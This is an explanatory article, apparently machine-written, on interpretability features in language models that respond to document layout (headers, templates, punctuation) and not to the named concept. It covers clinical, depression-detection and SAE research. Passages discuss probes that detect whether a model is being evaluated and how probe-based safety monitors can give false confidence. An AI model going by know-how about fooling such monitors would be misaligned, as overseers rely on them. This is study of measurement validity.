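# When an interpreted feature tracks document format instead of the concept it is named for

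## What does it mean for a feature to track format?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. In language models, much of this work consists of looking for features. Here, a feature is any unit or direction in a model's internal activations that someone proposes represents something in the input, such as a language, a famous bridge, or a psychiatric symptom. Researchers usually choose a feature's name by looking at the texts where its value is highest. The name can be wrong if the feature responds to a document's layout and the named concept just tends to appear in documents with that layout.

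Suppose a research team studies a language model using hospital records. The psychiatric clinic starts every note with the header "Chief complaint", under which clinicians write the patient's main reason for coming, and most other departments do not. The team finds a feature whose twenty strongest examples are all psychiatric notes about patients with low mood, so they name it "depressed mood". But the feature fires (its value rises above zero) on the header. If the team adds the header to a note about a sprained ankle, the feature fires just as strongly, and if they delete the header from a note about severe depression, it stays at zero.

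### Activations and candidate features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each layer takes in that vector and adds another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that researchers record. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues looked for symptoms of depression in Google's Gemma-3-27B-PT, which has 62 layers and keeps 5,376 numbers for each token.

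People use "feature" to mean several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, sparse autoencoder units and circuit components. The clinical cases mostly involve probes, group means and sparse autoencoders.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that is trained to predict a label from activations. Researchers collect texts with and without the label, record the activations, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$. A new text with activation $h$ gets the score $w \cdot h + b$. The direction $w$ is the candidate feature.

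Group means need even less machinery. Average the activations of the depressed texts, average those of the others, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{depressed}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

Some researchers use a group's average, its centroid, directly. Zhu and colleagues used the centroids of texts about mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality as three symptom vectors. They also made a general depression vector by averaging the three and subtracting the centroid of cheerful texts.

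It is easy to see how a header gets into such a direction. Say that the symptom shifts the average activation by a vector $s$, that the header shifts it by a vector $k$, and that the two shifts simply add. If a share $p_1$ of the depressed texts and a share $p_0$ of the others carry the header, then

$$v = s + (p_1 - p_0)\,k$$

When the header appears on 90% of the depressed texts and 10% of the others, the direction named after the symptom includes four fifths of the shift caused by the header.

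A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent, and the "depressed mood" feature of the example is one of these. For an activation vector $x$, the value of latent $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the latents' own directions:

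$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this form on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

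Nothing in that training objective refers to human concepts. If a header occurs in thousands of notes and shifts the activations the same way each time, training can easily produce a separate latent for it, whatever the notes describe.

### From tokens to one score per document

Latents have a value at every token, but labels such as "depressed" belong to whole documents. Pooling is the step that turns the values at $T$ tokens into one. Mean pooling averages them and max pooling keeps the largest:

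$$a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \qquad\qquad a_{\text{max}} = \max_{1 \le t \le T} a_t$$

A third practice is to read only the last token, whose vector can contain information from all the tokens before it. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) instead keeps only the strongest latents at each token and sums them across tokens.

These rules give a header very different weight. If the example latent has the value 10 on one header token and 0 on the other 499 tokens of a note, max pooling gives the note a score of 10 and mean pooling gives it 0.02. Using only the last token gives 0, although a probe on that token's full vector could still detect a trace of the header. Averaging dilutes layout that recurs down the page, such as bullets and separators, much less than it dilutes a single header. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM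 Activations* (2026) makes the general point that the mean dilutes signals carried by only a few tokens, while the maximum strengthens them but is more sensitive to outliers.

Pooling can also confound format with length. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that described the same patient with and without multiple-choice instructions. The instructions added 50 to 60 tokens, so the extra length alone would have changed a plain average over the prompt. They therefore also averaged over only the clinical text shared by both versions.

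No pooling rule is best everywhere. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on 17 concepts in three models and scored each by its AUC, the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one. Mean pooling averaged 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found the maximum worse than the last token in all six of its comparisons, but it used directions fitted at the last token, which favours the last token. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text*, however, the maximum was best on two of three tasks. A high AUC doesn't rule out an effect of layout, because a header that accompanies the label also raises the AUC.

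### Format, register, topic and symptom

Format is how a text is laid out: its headers, lists, separators, templates, placeholders and answer instructions. Register is the manner of writing, such as third-person clinical prose or first-person forum speech. Topic is what the text is about. Symptom content is whether the text attributes the symptom to someone. These can vary separately, as this sentence shows: "At the clinic she said that she had felt low and hopeless on most days for three weeks."

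| What changes | The rewritten text | A true "depressed mood" feature | The header detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Chief complaint: At the clinic she said that she had felt low and hopeless on most days for three weeks. | fires | fires |
| Register | was at the clinic, told them ive felt low and hopeless most days for like three weeks | fires | silent |
| Topic | At the bakery she said that she had felt low and hopeless on most days for three weeks. | fires | silent |
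| Symptom | At the clinic she said that she had not felt low or hopeless on any day for three weeks. | silent | silent |

Real texts usually differ from each other in more than one way. In a pilot run, Zhu and colleagues noticed that one of their six sources of symptom descriptions stood apart from the rest regardless of clinical similarity, which they attributed to its bullet-point lists. They then had another language model rewrite every excerpt as third-person prose. This was a sensible precaution, but it changed format and register together, so it cannot show which of them had set the source apart.

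Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of layout and tone in a case from outside medicine, and found that layout mattered far more for the probe she tested. She studied probes that supposedly detect whether a model is processing a test or a request from an ordinary user. She trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish standard benchmark questions from chat messages. The probe classed about 0% of chat messages as tests when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone, but 94.5% when they were rewritten in benchmark layout, for instance as multiple-choice questions.

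### Four possibilities behind one name

A format confound is an association between format and label that lets a feature predict the label without representing the target concept (what the feature is supposed to stand for). Its strength depends on where the texts come from. In the extreme case, every depressed patient's note has the header and no other note does. Four different features then look identical. The values below are invented, with 10 as the maximum.

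| Feature | Header and symptom | Header only | Symptom only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure format detector | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of format and concept | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Concept feature that works in one format | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept feature that holds across formats | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The confounded collection contains only the cases in the first and last columns, where the four rows are identical. More notes of the same sort or a better classifier will not help tell the rows apart. The rows differ only in the two middle columns, which cover notes with the header about people who are not depressed and texts without the header about depressed people.

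Devbunova's probe fits the top row closely. It classed as tests 98.8% of the benchmark questions, 94.5% of the chat messages in benchmark layout, and none of the conversational texts, whether they were ordinary chat or stand-ins for test prompts. After she retrained it on all four groups, it classed as tests 98.5% of the benchmark questions, 7.2% of the reformatted chat, 100% of the conversational stand-ins and 0% of the ordinary chat. This looks like the bottom row, with a small remaining effect of format. The retraining result is less firm than the first because the stand-ins were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which the probe may partly have learned to recognise. Both results come from a single model.

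Examples that seem to fit the bottom row need the same scrutiny. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found latents that fired on a patient's story whether or not multiple-choice instructions followed it. But in models of this kind, a token's activations don't depend on later text, so instructions at the end of a prompt cannot change the activations on the story. Those latents also came from a contrast between medical and non-medical text. They are good candidates for features that track medical topic, but the comparison doesn't show how they would respond to the same story under headers or in a template.

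### Where the error lies

A "Chief complaint" detector is a reasonable thing for a language model to learn, because the model is trained to predict the next token and the text after that header differs from the text after "Discharge medications". Layout features were among the earliest found in language networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers inspecting single neurons in 2015 and 2016 found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. These neurons weren't considered defects, because nobody had labeled them as tracking anything else.

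Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate two senses of "feature" that researchers tend to conflate. One is the internal component, which philosophers call the vehicle, and the other is the property of the input that it represents, called its content. In the running example, the team found a real vehicle but labeled it with the wrong content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation one of cats and not of dogs or "cat-shaped things". The similar question here is whether the component represents depression or the format of the documents in which depression appears. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes from the philosophy of science the condition that a component be active when the concept is present. That condition alone can't settle the question, because the header detector meets it throughout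 the team's collection.

If the model also uses the header to make its prediction, that would be a defect in the model, whatever the latent is called. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) worry about this in models that predict from a discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days. Templates, section headers and separators may correlate with death because of how a hospital keeps its records, and a model that relies on them can fail at another hospital. Whether the model relies on the header is a separate question from what the latent responds to. Templeton and colleagues also ask these questions separately, first checking whether the concept is reliably present when a feature is active, and then whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

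### Why the name matters in use

If the team's latent were used in a monitor that checks conversations for signs of depression, the monitor would miss people in distress, because they do not type "Chief complaint", and it would raise an alarm when a user pasted in an old hospital letter about an ankle. The problem is harder to notice when a latent tracks both format and concept, because within either format it ranks depressed texts above the others, but it shows up when someone sets an alarm threshold. On the invented values above, a threshold of 7 misses every depressed person who writes without the header, and a threshold of 4 flags every note that has it. Devbunova warns of false confidence from probe-based monitoring, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

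In a clinical audit, a wrong name can hide the fault the audit is meant to find. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing clinicians the latents that were active behind a recommendation, with names such as "interstitial edema". The paper calls this post hoc auditing, which cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Even so, a doctor who sees "depressed mood" on the list will reasonably conclude that the model picked up a symptom. Mu and Chen's method removes only the latents that an automated naming step marks as artefacts. A latent that detects headers but has a clinical name would be kept, and would appear in the audit trail as medical evidence.

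Steering means adding or amplifying a feature's contribution to change the output. For a latent, one adds a multiple of its direction $W^{dec}_i$ to the activations. Somebody who wants gentler replies to depressed users might turn the "depressed mood" latent down and find that the model only writes fewer headers, or that nothing changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." If a feature's name is wrong, there is no reason to expect steering to have the intended effect, and even a correct name does not guarantee it. Agarwal found that some of the pooling rules that were best at detecting a concept produced directions that had almost no effect when she steered with them.

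## How does format become tied to the label in a text corpus?

The "Chief complaint" header misled the invented research team because one clinic used it and most other departments did not. Real corpora acquire such links between format and label in several ways. Some of these links contain real clinical information, which makes them harder to dismiss, but even those that contain none can give a feature impressive scores.

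### What a template detector can score

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 notes about patients with some condition and 1,000 notes about patients without it. Clinicians used a template for 80% of the positive notes and 10% of the negative ones. A latent that responds only to the template has the value 10 on every note that uses it and 0 on every other note.

To get the AUC, pair every positive note with every negative one and count ties as half. In 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs, the positive note has the template and the negative note lacks it. Both notes have it in 8% of pairs and neither has it in 18%, so 26% of pairs are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. For any shares $p_1$ of positive and $p_0$ of negative notes with the template,

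$$\text{AUC} = p_1(1-p_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1p_0 + (1-p_1)(1-p_0)\right] = 0.5 + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

The latent fires on 900 notes, 800 of them positive, so its precision is 89%. Many researchers would readily give a clinical name to a latent with these scores.

At a hospital where every note uses the template, the latent gives every pair of positive and negative notes a tie, so its AUC is 0.5. At a hospital with the opposite habit, where 10% of positive notes and 80% of negative ones use the template, the AUC is 0.15. The problem is already detectable in the original collection, where the AUC is 0.5 both among the 900 notes with the template and among the 1,100 without it.

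The precision is also fragile because it depends on half the notes being positive, which is common in research collections and rare in hospitals. If 5% of patients have the condition and the template habits stay the same, precision falls to 30% while the AUC stays at 0.85.

### Four causal structures

The figures above don't depend on why the template and the condition go together. What the template reveals about a patient does.

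| Structure | How format and label become linked | What the format reveals about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Each hospital or clinic has its own template and its own share of positive patients | Where the patient was treated, and so how common the condition is there |
| Selection | Researchers collect positive texts in one place and negative texts in another | Nothing beyond how the researchers collected the texts |
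| Consequence of severity | Staff respond to a sicker patient with more questions, longer notes or a special form | Something about the patient's condition, as long as staff keep responding in the same way |
| Writing to order | Somebody writes texts for each label, following a recipe | Nothing, and there may be no patient |

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, work out the common-cause case. They draw one arrow from the source of a text to its wording and another from the source to its label. If $F$ stands for the parts of a text that don't depend on the label, such as a local template, and $z$ for the source, then

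$$P(\text{label} \mid F) = \sum_z P(\text{label} \mid z)\,P(z \mid F)$$

A classifier can infer the source from the template and then the label from the source. After deployment, the template usually still identifies the source, but inferring the label from the source fails when the share of positive patients at each source changes. Tan and colleagues call this change provenance shift.

### Positives from one place, negatives from another

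Reddit supplies a lot of the text for mental health research because its forums, called subreddits, come with a topic attached. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, took their positive posts from forums such as r/depression and r/schizophrenia. Their control posts came from forums on politics, sports, bicycle touring and confidence. The two groups differ in layout as well as subject: 3.0% of the mental health posts contain links, against 26.1% of the control posts, and the mental health posts average 1,285 characters, against 852. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa reached an F1 of up to 99.54% on held-out posts. (F1 combines precision with the share of positives found, and 100% is perfect.)

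Links alone cannot explain this score, because by the formula above, a latent that fired on every post without a link would have an AUC of only 0.62. The difference in subject probably could explain it, since people rarely discuss antipsychotics on a cycling forum. But a search of this corpus for features of mental disorder will probably also turn up detectors of links and length.

Hasan and Saquer also tested forums that the classifier had not seen, and F1 fell only to 95.96%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new test also compared mental health forums with unrelated ones, this time about travel and geopolitics. They argue that the variety of control topics in a companion dataset, which has the same control forums, prevented confounding by subject matter. Variety stops a classifier from relying on any single control topic, but the classifier can still rely on what all the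 control forums have in common, which is that none of them is about mental health.

The same benchmark shows that length can correlate with the label in either direction. In its suicide dataset, where the controls include posts from r/bipolar and r/socialanxiety, the positive posts are shorter, averaging 851 characters against 1,053. A feature that detects long posts would therefore seem to detect mental disorder in the other dataset and the absence of suicidal thoughts in this one.

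Some corpora use the forum itself as the label. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) uses one with 54,412 posts from five subreddits, in which r/OffMyChest counts as a condition alongside depression and bipolar disorder. Because every post from a forum gets the same label, such a corpus has no positive and negative posts from the same forum to compare.

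Keyword searches can select negative examples that contain the concept's own vocabulary. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on detecting depression, labeled posts from r/depression as positive and found negatives by searching all of Reddit for words such as "sad" and "friendship". It deleted mentions of r/depression from the texts, which removed one obvious clue to the label. But the search favored negative posts that contain the word "sad", so a feature that responds to talk of sadness could do worse on this dataset than one that responds to the posting habits of r/depression.

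Matching the sources avoids most of this problem. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) uses a Reddit dataset called SMHD, whose builders chose control users who posted in the same subreddits as the diagnosed users, and about as often. They also removed the diagnosed users' posts about mental health. Differences between forums can therefore less easily explain a feature's score. But the labels describe the people who wrote the posts, and most posts by a person with depression don't mention depression. This makes SMHD poorly suited to finding a feature that should fire when a text mentions a symptom.

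### Clinics with their own forms

In a corpus of hospital notes, format can become tied to the label when departments use different forms. Tan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects discussions of what a patient wants from care near the end of life. These discussions are common in notes by palliative care specialists and rare in notes from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists also have their own form, the form predicts the discussion. If they then start routinely screening every admitted patient, the discussions will become rarer in their notes while the form stays the same, and a classifier that relies on the form will report too many.

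A palliative care form carries clinical information, because the patient's condition leads to a referral and the referral leads to the form. But the form is evidence about the referral, and a feature named "discussion of care goals" is supposed to respond to a discussion in the note.

In the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), which has 4,405 annotated passages about patients' living conditions and habits, labels are correlated with sources. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that 41.1% of the passages from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington mention drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III, a de-identified collection of intensive-care records. On these counts, a latent that only recognised Washington's notes would have an AUC of 0.62 for drug abuse.

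Ding and colleagues think the gap probably reflects how the two sites sampled their notes rather than the rate of drug abuse at each. For 71% of the training set, the corpus builders had sought out notes with risk factors. So selection adds to the effect of the common cause, and we can't use the gap to infer the rate among patients at either hospital.

Tan and colleagues measured how such a link can affect a classifier. They resampled SHAC so that positives were about four times as common in one source as in the other, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it with the ratio reversed. (The link in the 80%/10% example is slightly stronger, with positives 4.9 times as common among notes with the template.) They did the same with a MIMIC dataset on mortality and a hate speech dataset. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the combination of label and source it handled worst.

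| Training | SHAC, drug abuse | MIMIC, mortality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| After discarding texts until label and source were unrelated | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

On average, discarding data worked better than any of the more elaborate remedies tested. But the effect on SHAC was small, and the mortality classifier still did badly after balancing, so the source explains only part of its poor performance. The experiment tested whole classifiers, which can identify a source by its vocabulary as well as its layout, so it shows that a link between source and label does harm but not how much of that harm comes from format.

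Removing the source's influence can also reduce accuracy, because a format cue helps prediction as long as its link to the label lasts. Ding and colleagues adjusted their classifier by adding the source as an input during training and averaging over the possible sources at prediction. The adjusted version did better when positives became more common in the MIMIC notes, but the unadjusted version did slightly better when they became more common in the Washington notes, where they had already been more common during training.

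### When staff respond to the patient's condition

Suppose a psychiatric ward checks patients at high risk of suicide every fifteen minutes and records each check on its own line. These patients' notes fill up with short lines that start with a time. A latent that fires on this layout tracks risk, or at least the ward's judgment of risk. It can help predict which patients on this ward are in danger, but it would be a mistake to claim that it represents suicidal thinking, because it would also fire on a night watchman's log.

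Staff language can carry information about a patient's state. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 1,108 primary care visits. They counted 253 patients as depressed, based on a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. A logistic regression on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise the text) had an AUC of 0.71 using only the providers' words and 0.72 using only the patients'. GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model prompted without examples, reached 0.74 with either speaker's words. A third method, which counts words in psychological categories, was close to chance when it used only one speaker's words.

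In the first 128 tokens, GPT-OSS had an AUC of 0.68 from the patients' words and 0.59 from the providers', and the AUC from the providers' words caught up only later. This is consistent with doctors responding to what they hear, although a doctor who already knows a patient's history might also talk differently. In visits with depressed patients, providers used more first-person pronouns, talked more about substance use, and used fewer numbers.

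Chen and colleagues studied speech, not layout, so their results don't show that sicker patients get longer or differently structured notes. But they do show that researchers can't assume everything outside the patient's own words is noise. Researchers who balance a test set until staff language no longer predicts depression may remove real information about the illness along with the effects of the clinic's habits.

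Placeholders, the marks that replace names, dates and places in de-identified text, could become linked to a label in more than one way. A very sick patient sees more specialists on more dates, so the notes may contain more placeholders, which would make them a consequence of severity. Two hospitals may also use different placeholder styles, which would make the hospital a common cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that placeholders in their manual transcripts inflated the measured error rate of the automatic transcripts. They used the manual transcripts only to measure that error rate. Had they used manual transcripts for the depressed patients and automatic ones for the rest, the placeholders would have indicated which patients were depressed. The SINAI team replaced every username with the word "user", which could also create a link to the label if one group of posts contained more usernames.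 Neither team tested whether placeholders predicted depression, so this route is plausible but has much less evidence than the difference between sources.

### Questions that reveal the diagnosis

The best-documented case in depression research concerns interviewers. DAIC-WOZ is a collection of 189 interviews conducted by Ellie, an animated character whom a person in another room controls using a fixed set of 191 prompts. In the 2024 paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues trained classifiers to detect depression from the participants' words alone or from Ellie's words alone. Their graph-based classifier had an F1 of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 0.72 and 0.84.

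The cause is the interview script. Ellie could ask any participant whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, but a "yes" led to further questions, such as "do you still go to therapy now". In one interview that the paper examines closely, the graph-based classifier relied on four of Ellie's questions and gave no weight to the one about diagnosis. The position of these questions also matters. The BERT classifier did as well on the second half of Ellie's side of the interview as on all of it, but its F1 fell to 0.60 on the first half.

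Ellie's follow-up questions depend on the participant's history, so they carry clinical information. But they are a bad basis for a feature called "depressed mood", because a person who recovered years ago can trigger them and a person with severe undiagnosed depression may not.

The original comparison used only 35 evaluation interviews, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.88 corresponds to about one interview. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, using held-out test interviews and two more corpora, with mixed results. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the graph-based classifier still scored slightly higher with Ellie's words than with the participants' (0.62 against 0.59), but a transformer classifier scored much lower with Ellie's (0.53 against 0.68). The largest effect was in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, where the transformer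 scored 0.98 with the interviewers' words and 0.79 with the participants'.

That 0.98 deserves some caution because it is based on automatic transcripts. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so the team extracted the interviewer's speech from the gaps between the participant's turns and ran automatic speech recognition on it. They did the same for the third corpus, E-DAIC, and in one sample transcript the interviewer says "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of a conversation about coping, which looks like a transcription error. If such errors are more common in one group's recordings, a classifier could use them in addition to the questions.

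### When the text and the score come from the same answers

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, found a different problem that is easy to confuse with a format confound. They gave 110 participants, recruited at a university, two interviews in one sitting. One was a broad life history. The other consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about the symptoms of major depression, and the number of symptoms present was the participant's depression score. They then prompted three language models to infer the ten symptoms from the transcript of one interview or the other.

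In a Mirror evaluation, the model reads the same answers that produced the score. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the models' predictions and two measures of depression: the interview score and the PHQ-9, which participants filled in separately.

| Model | Symptom interview, against interview score | Life history, against interview score | Symptom interview, against PHQ-9 | Life history, against PHQ-9 |
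|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The symptom interview loses its advantage when the outcome is measured with a separate questionnaire. Li and colleagues attribute this to criterion contamination, which means that the outcome comes partly from the same information used to predict it. In their view, a Mirror evaluation measures how reliably a model can act as a second scorer of the interview, but does not show that it can detect depression elsewhere.

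The drop from 0.90 to 0.53 is less dramatic than it appears, because the interview score itself correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58. Even a model that recovered every answer perfectly could hardly have done better. The life histories predicted the PHQ-9 just as well, which is more informative. The life history interviews also asked about sleep and appetite, but leaving out either symptom barely changed the correlations.

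Criterion contamination is a separate problem from layout. When a participant says "yes" to a question about feeling hopeless, the transcript contains the symptom, and a feature that fires on that answer may well be responding to the intended concept. Rewriting the interview as continuous prose would remove the question-and-answer layout but not the contamination. Replacing the interview score with the PHQ-9 would remove the contamination, but a feature that responds to the layout would still do so. A study that predicts symptom interview scores from the interviews themselves can have both problems and needs both changes.

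### Texts written to order

When people are given a label and asked to write a text that fits it, the writing habits that go with that instruction predict the label. MedNLI, a medical dataset from 2018, is an early example. Its builders gave doctors a sentence from a patient's history and asked them to write one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model is supposed to classify each statement as one of the three by comparing it with the original sentence.

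*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the MedNLI dataset, reported that a classifier that never saw the original sentence reached an F1 of 61.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) confirmed the result (62.6%) and identified patterns in how doctors had written the statements. To write a false statement, doctors often said that nothing was wrong with the patient, for instance that the heart rhythm was normal. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% were labeled "contradiction". For a statement that might be true, doctors tended to give a plausible cause of the patient's condition, such as a drug overdose.

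These are habits of wording and content. Length, the most obvious format cue, did not reveal the label, since statements averaged between 5.2 and 5.6 words for all three labels. But the habits became tied to the labels in the same way a template would, and the writers' clinical expertise did not prevent it.

Language models make it easy to tie format to the label on a large scale. If a team generates 1,000 notes with the prompt "write a note about a depressed patient" and 1,000 with "write a note about a healthy patient", any difference in layout between the two batches predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly. Changing only one word between the prompts, as here, helps, but the model might still write longer notes or add a risk assessment section when the patient is depressed.

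In the closest documented case, only one of the two classes consisted of generated texts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets and looked at which SAE latents predicted each label best. In a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it seemed to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last token of each text, which was the only token their probes read, and found that the generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

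In another dataset, headlines were labeled by whether they had appeared during Barack Obama's presidency. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.78, and its automatically generated description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". This example is weaker because such descriptions can be wrong, and nobody has shown what this latent responds to. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but the same procedure described it as responding to the names of researchers.

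The team also found faults in the labels themselves. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and in many of these cases the latent appeared to be right. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Wrong labels made a good feature look worse here, which is the opposite of what the full stops did for an irrelevant feature.

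Kantamneni and colleagues could have found the punctuation problem without an SAE. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same activations also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The fault was in the dataset, and two quite different methods both detected punctuation instead of the concept.

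## Why do searches for features select format detectors?

Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the latent that fired on full stops because its average value differed between human and generated texts. Most searches for features similarly compare each latent's values on texts with and without the concept, and keep the latents whose values differ most. The comparison doesn't check whether the concept caused the difference, so a latent that responds to a template can score as well as or better than one that responds to a symptom.

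### The usual search

After pooling each latent's values into one number per text, the researchers score the latent by how much that number differs between the two collections. Kantamneni and colleagues used the absolute difference in means and usually kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences. This favours latents that simply have large values. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, therefore divided the difference by the pooled standard deviation $s_i$, which gives a measure called Cohen's $d$:

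$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,+} - \bar{a}_i^{\,-}}{s_i}$$

Other scores ignore how strongly a latent fires and count only how often. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for latents that show whether a model knows facts about a film, song, city or basketball player. Its score is the share of known entities on which a latent fires minus the share of unknown ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) used a similar score on a speech model and kept six latents for each emotion. All six for anger had the maximum score of 1, so they fired in the angry condition and not in the matched neutral one. But a latent for loud speech might get the same score, since angry people tend to speak loudly.

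*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) fits a logistic regression on the latents with the largest mean differences, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then orders the latents by the size of their weights and by how consistently they rank across repeated fits.

### How the template latent scores

In the corpus of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative notes, clinicians used a template for 80% of the positive notes and 10% of the negative ones. If a researcher searches for latents that fire on at least 70% of the positive notes and at most 10% of the negative ones, the template latent meets both criteria, even though they seem strict.

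Suppose the dictionary also contains a latent that does respond to the symptom. It fires on only 60% of the positive notes, because some notes give a diagnosis without describing the patient's mood, and it also fires on 5% of the negative notes. Both latents have the value 10 when they fire.

| | Template latent | Symptom latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on positive notes | 80% | 60% |
| Fires on negative notes | 10% | 5% |
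| Difference in means | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ratio of firing rates | 8 | 12 |
| Passes the filter | yes | no |

The symptom latent ranks higher only by the ratio, and the filter removes it before the ratio is applied. The numbers here are invented, so they can't show how often this happens, but there is reason to expect it. A template uses the same words every time, so a latent can detect nearly every instance. A symptom latent is likely to miss more, because people describe low mood in many different ways.

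A contrast between groups does remove some format latents, because a template that both groups use equally often gives its latent a mean difference of zero. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses this to discard latents for grammar and syntax, which fire in every kind of text. But the same step keeps latents for any layout that is more common in one group. The paper states that such statistics do not determine whether a latent is relevant in meaning, and it adds a second stage that checks whether the proposed concept is visible in the texts where each remaining latent fires.

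Adding a regression doesn't reliably remove format detectors either. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE latents to separate harmful from harmless requests about biology. A latent that fired on instructions for formatting an academic paper, such as word counts and italic headers, often received a large weight towards "harmless". It fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, with most of its activity on harmless prompts. When the team removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on human-written prompts. A researcher who judged latents by their contribution to the synthetic scores would therefore have kept this one.

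A latent can also score almost perfectly while responding only to specific wording. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset of sentences that did or did not mention a living room, and one latent separated them with an AUC of 0.99. After they translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64. The latent responded to the English phrase, and the original dataset had no examples that could distinguish the phrase from its meaning.

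### More data and stricter tests

When a researcher searches thousands of latents, some may also differ between the groups by luck, which is known as the multiple testing problem. If none of an SAE's 16,384 latents had anything to do with the label and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, about 819 would pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each latent needs a p-value below about 0.000003. For a comparison of two firing rates, this requires a difference of about 4.7 standard errors.

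The template latent clears this easily. With $n$ notes in each group, its difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.8 - 0.1}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 / n}}$$

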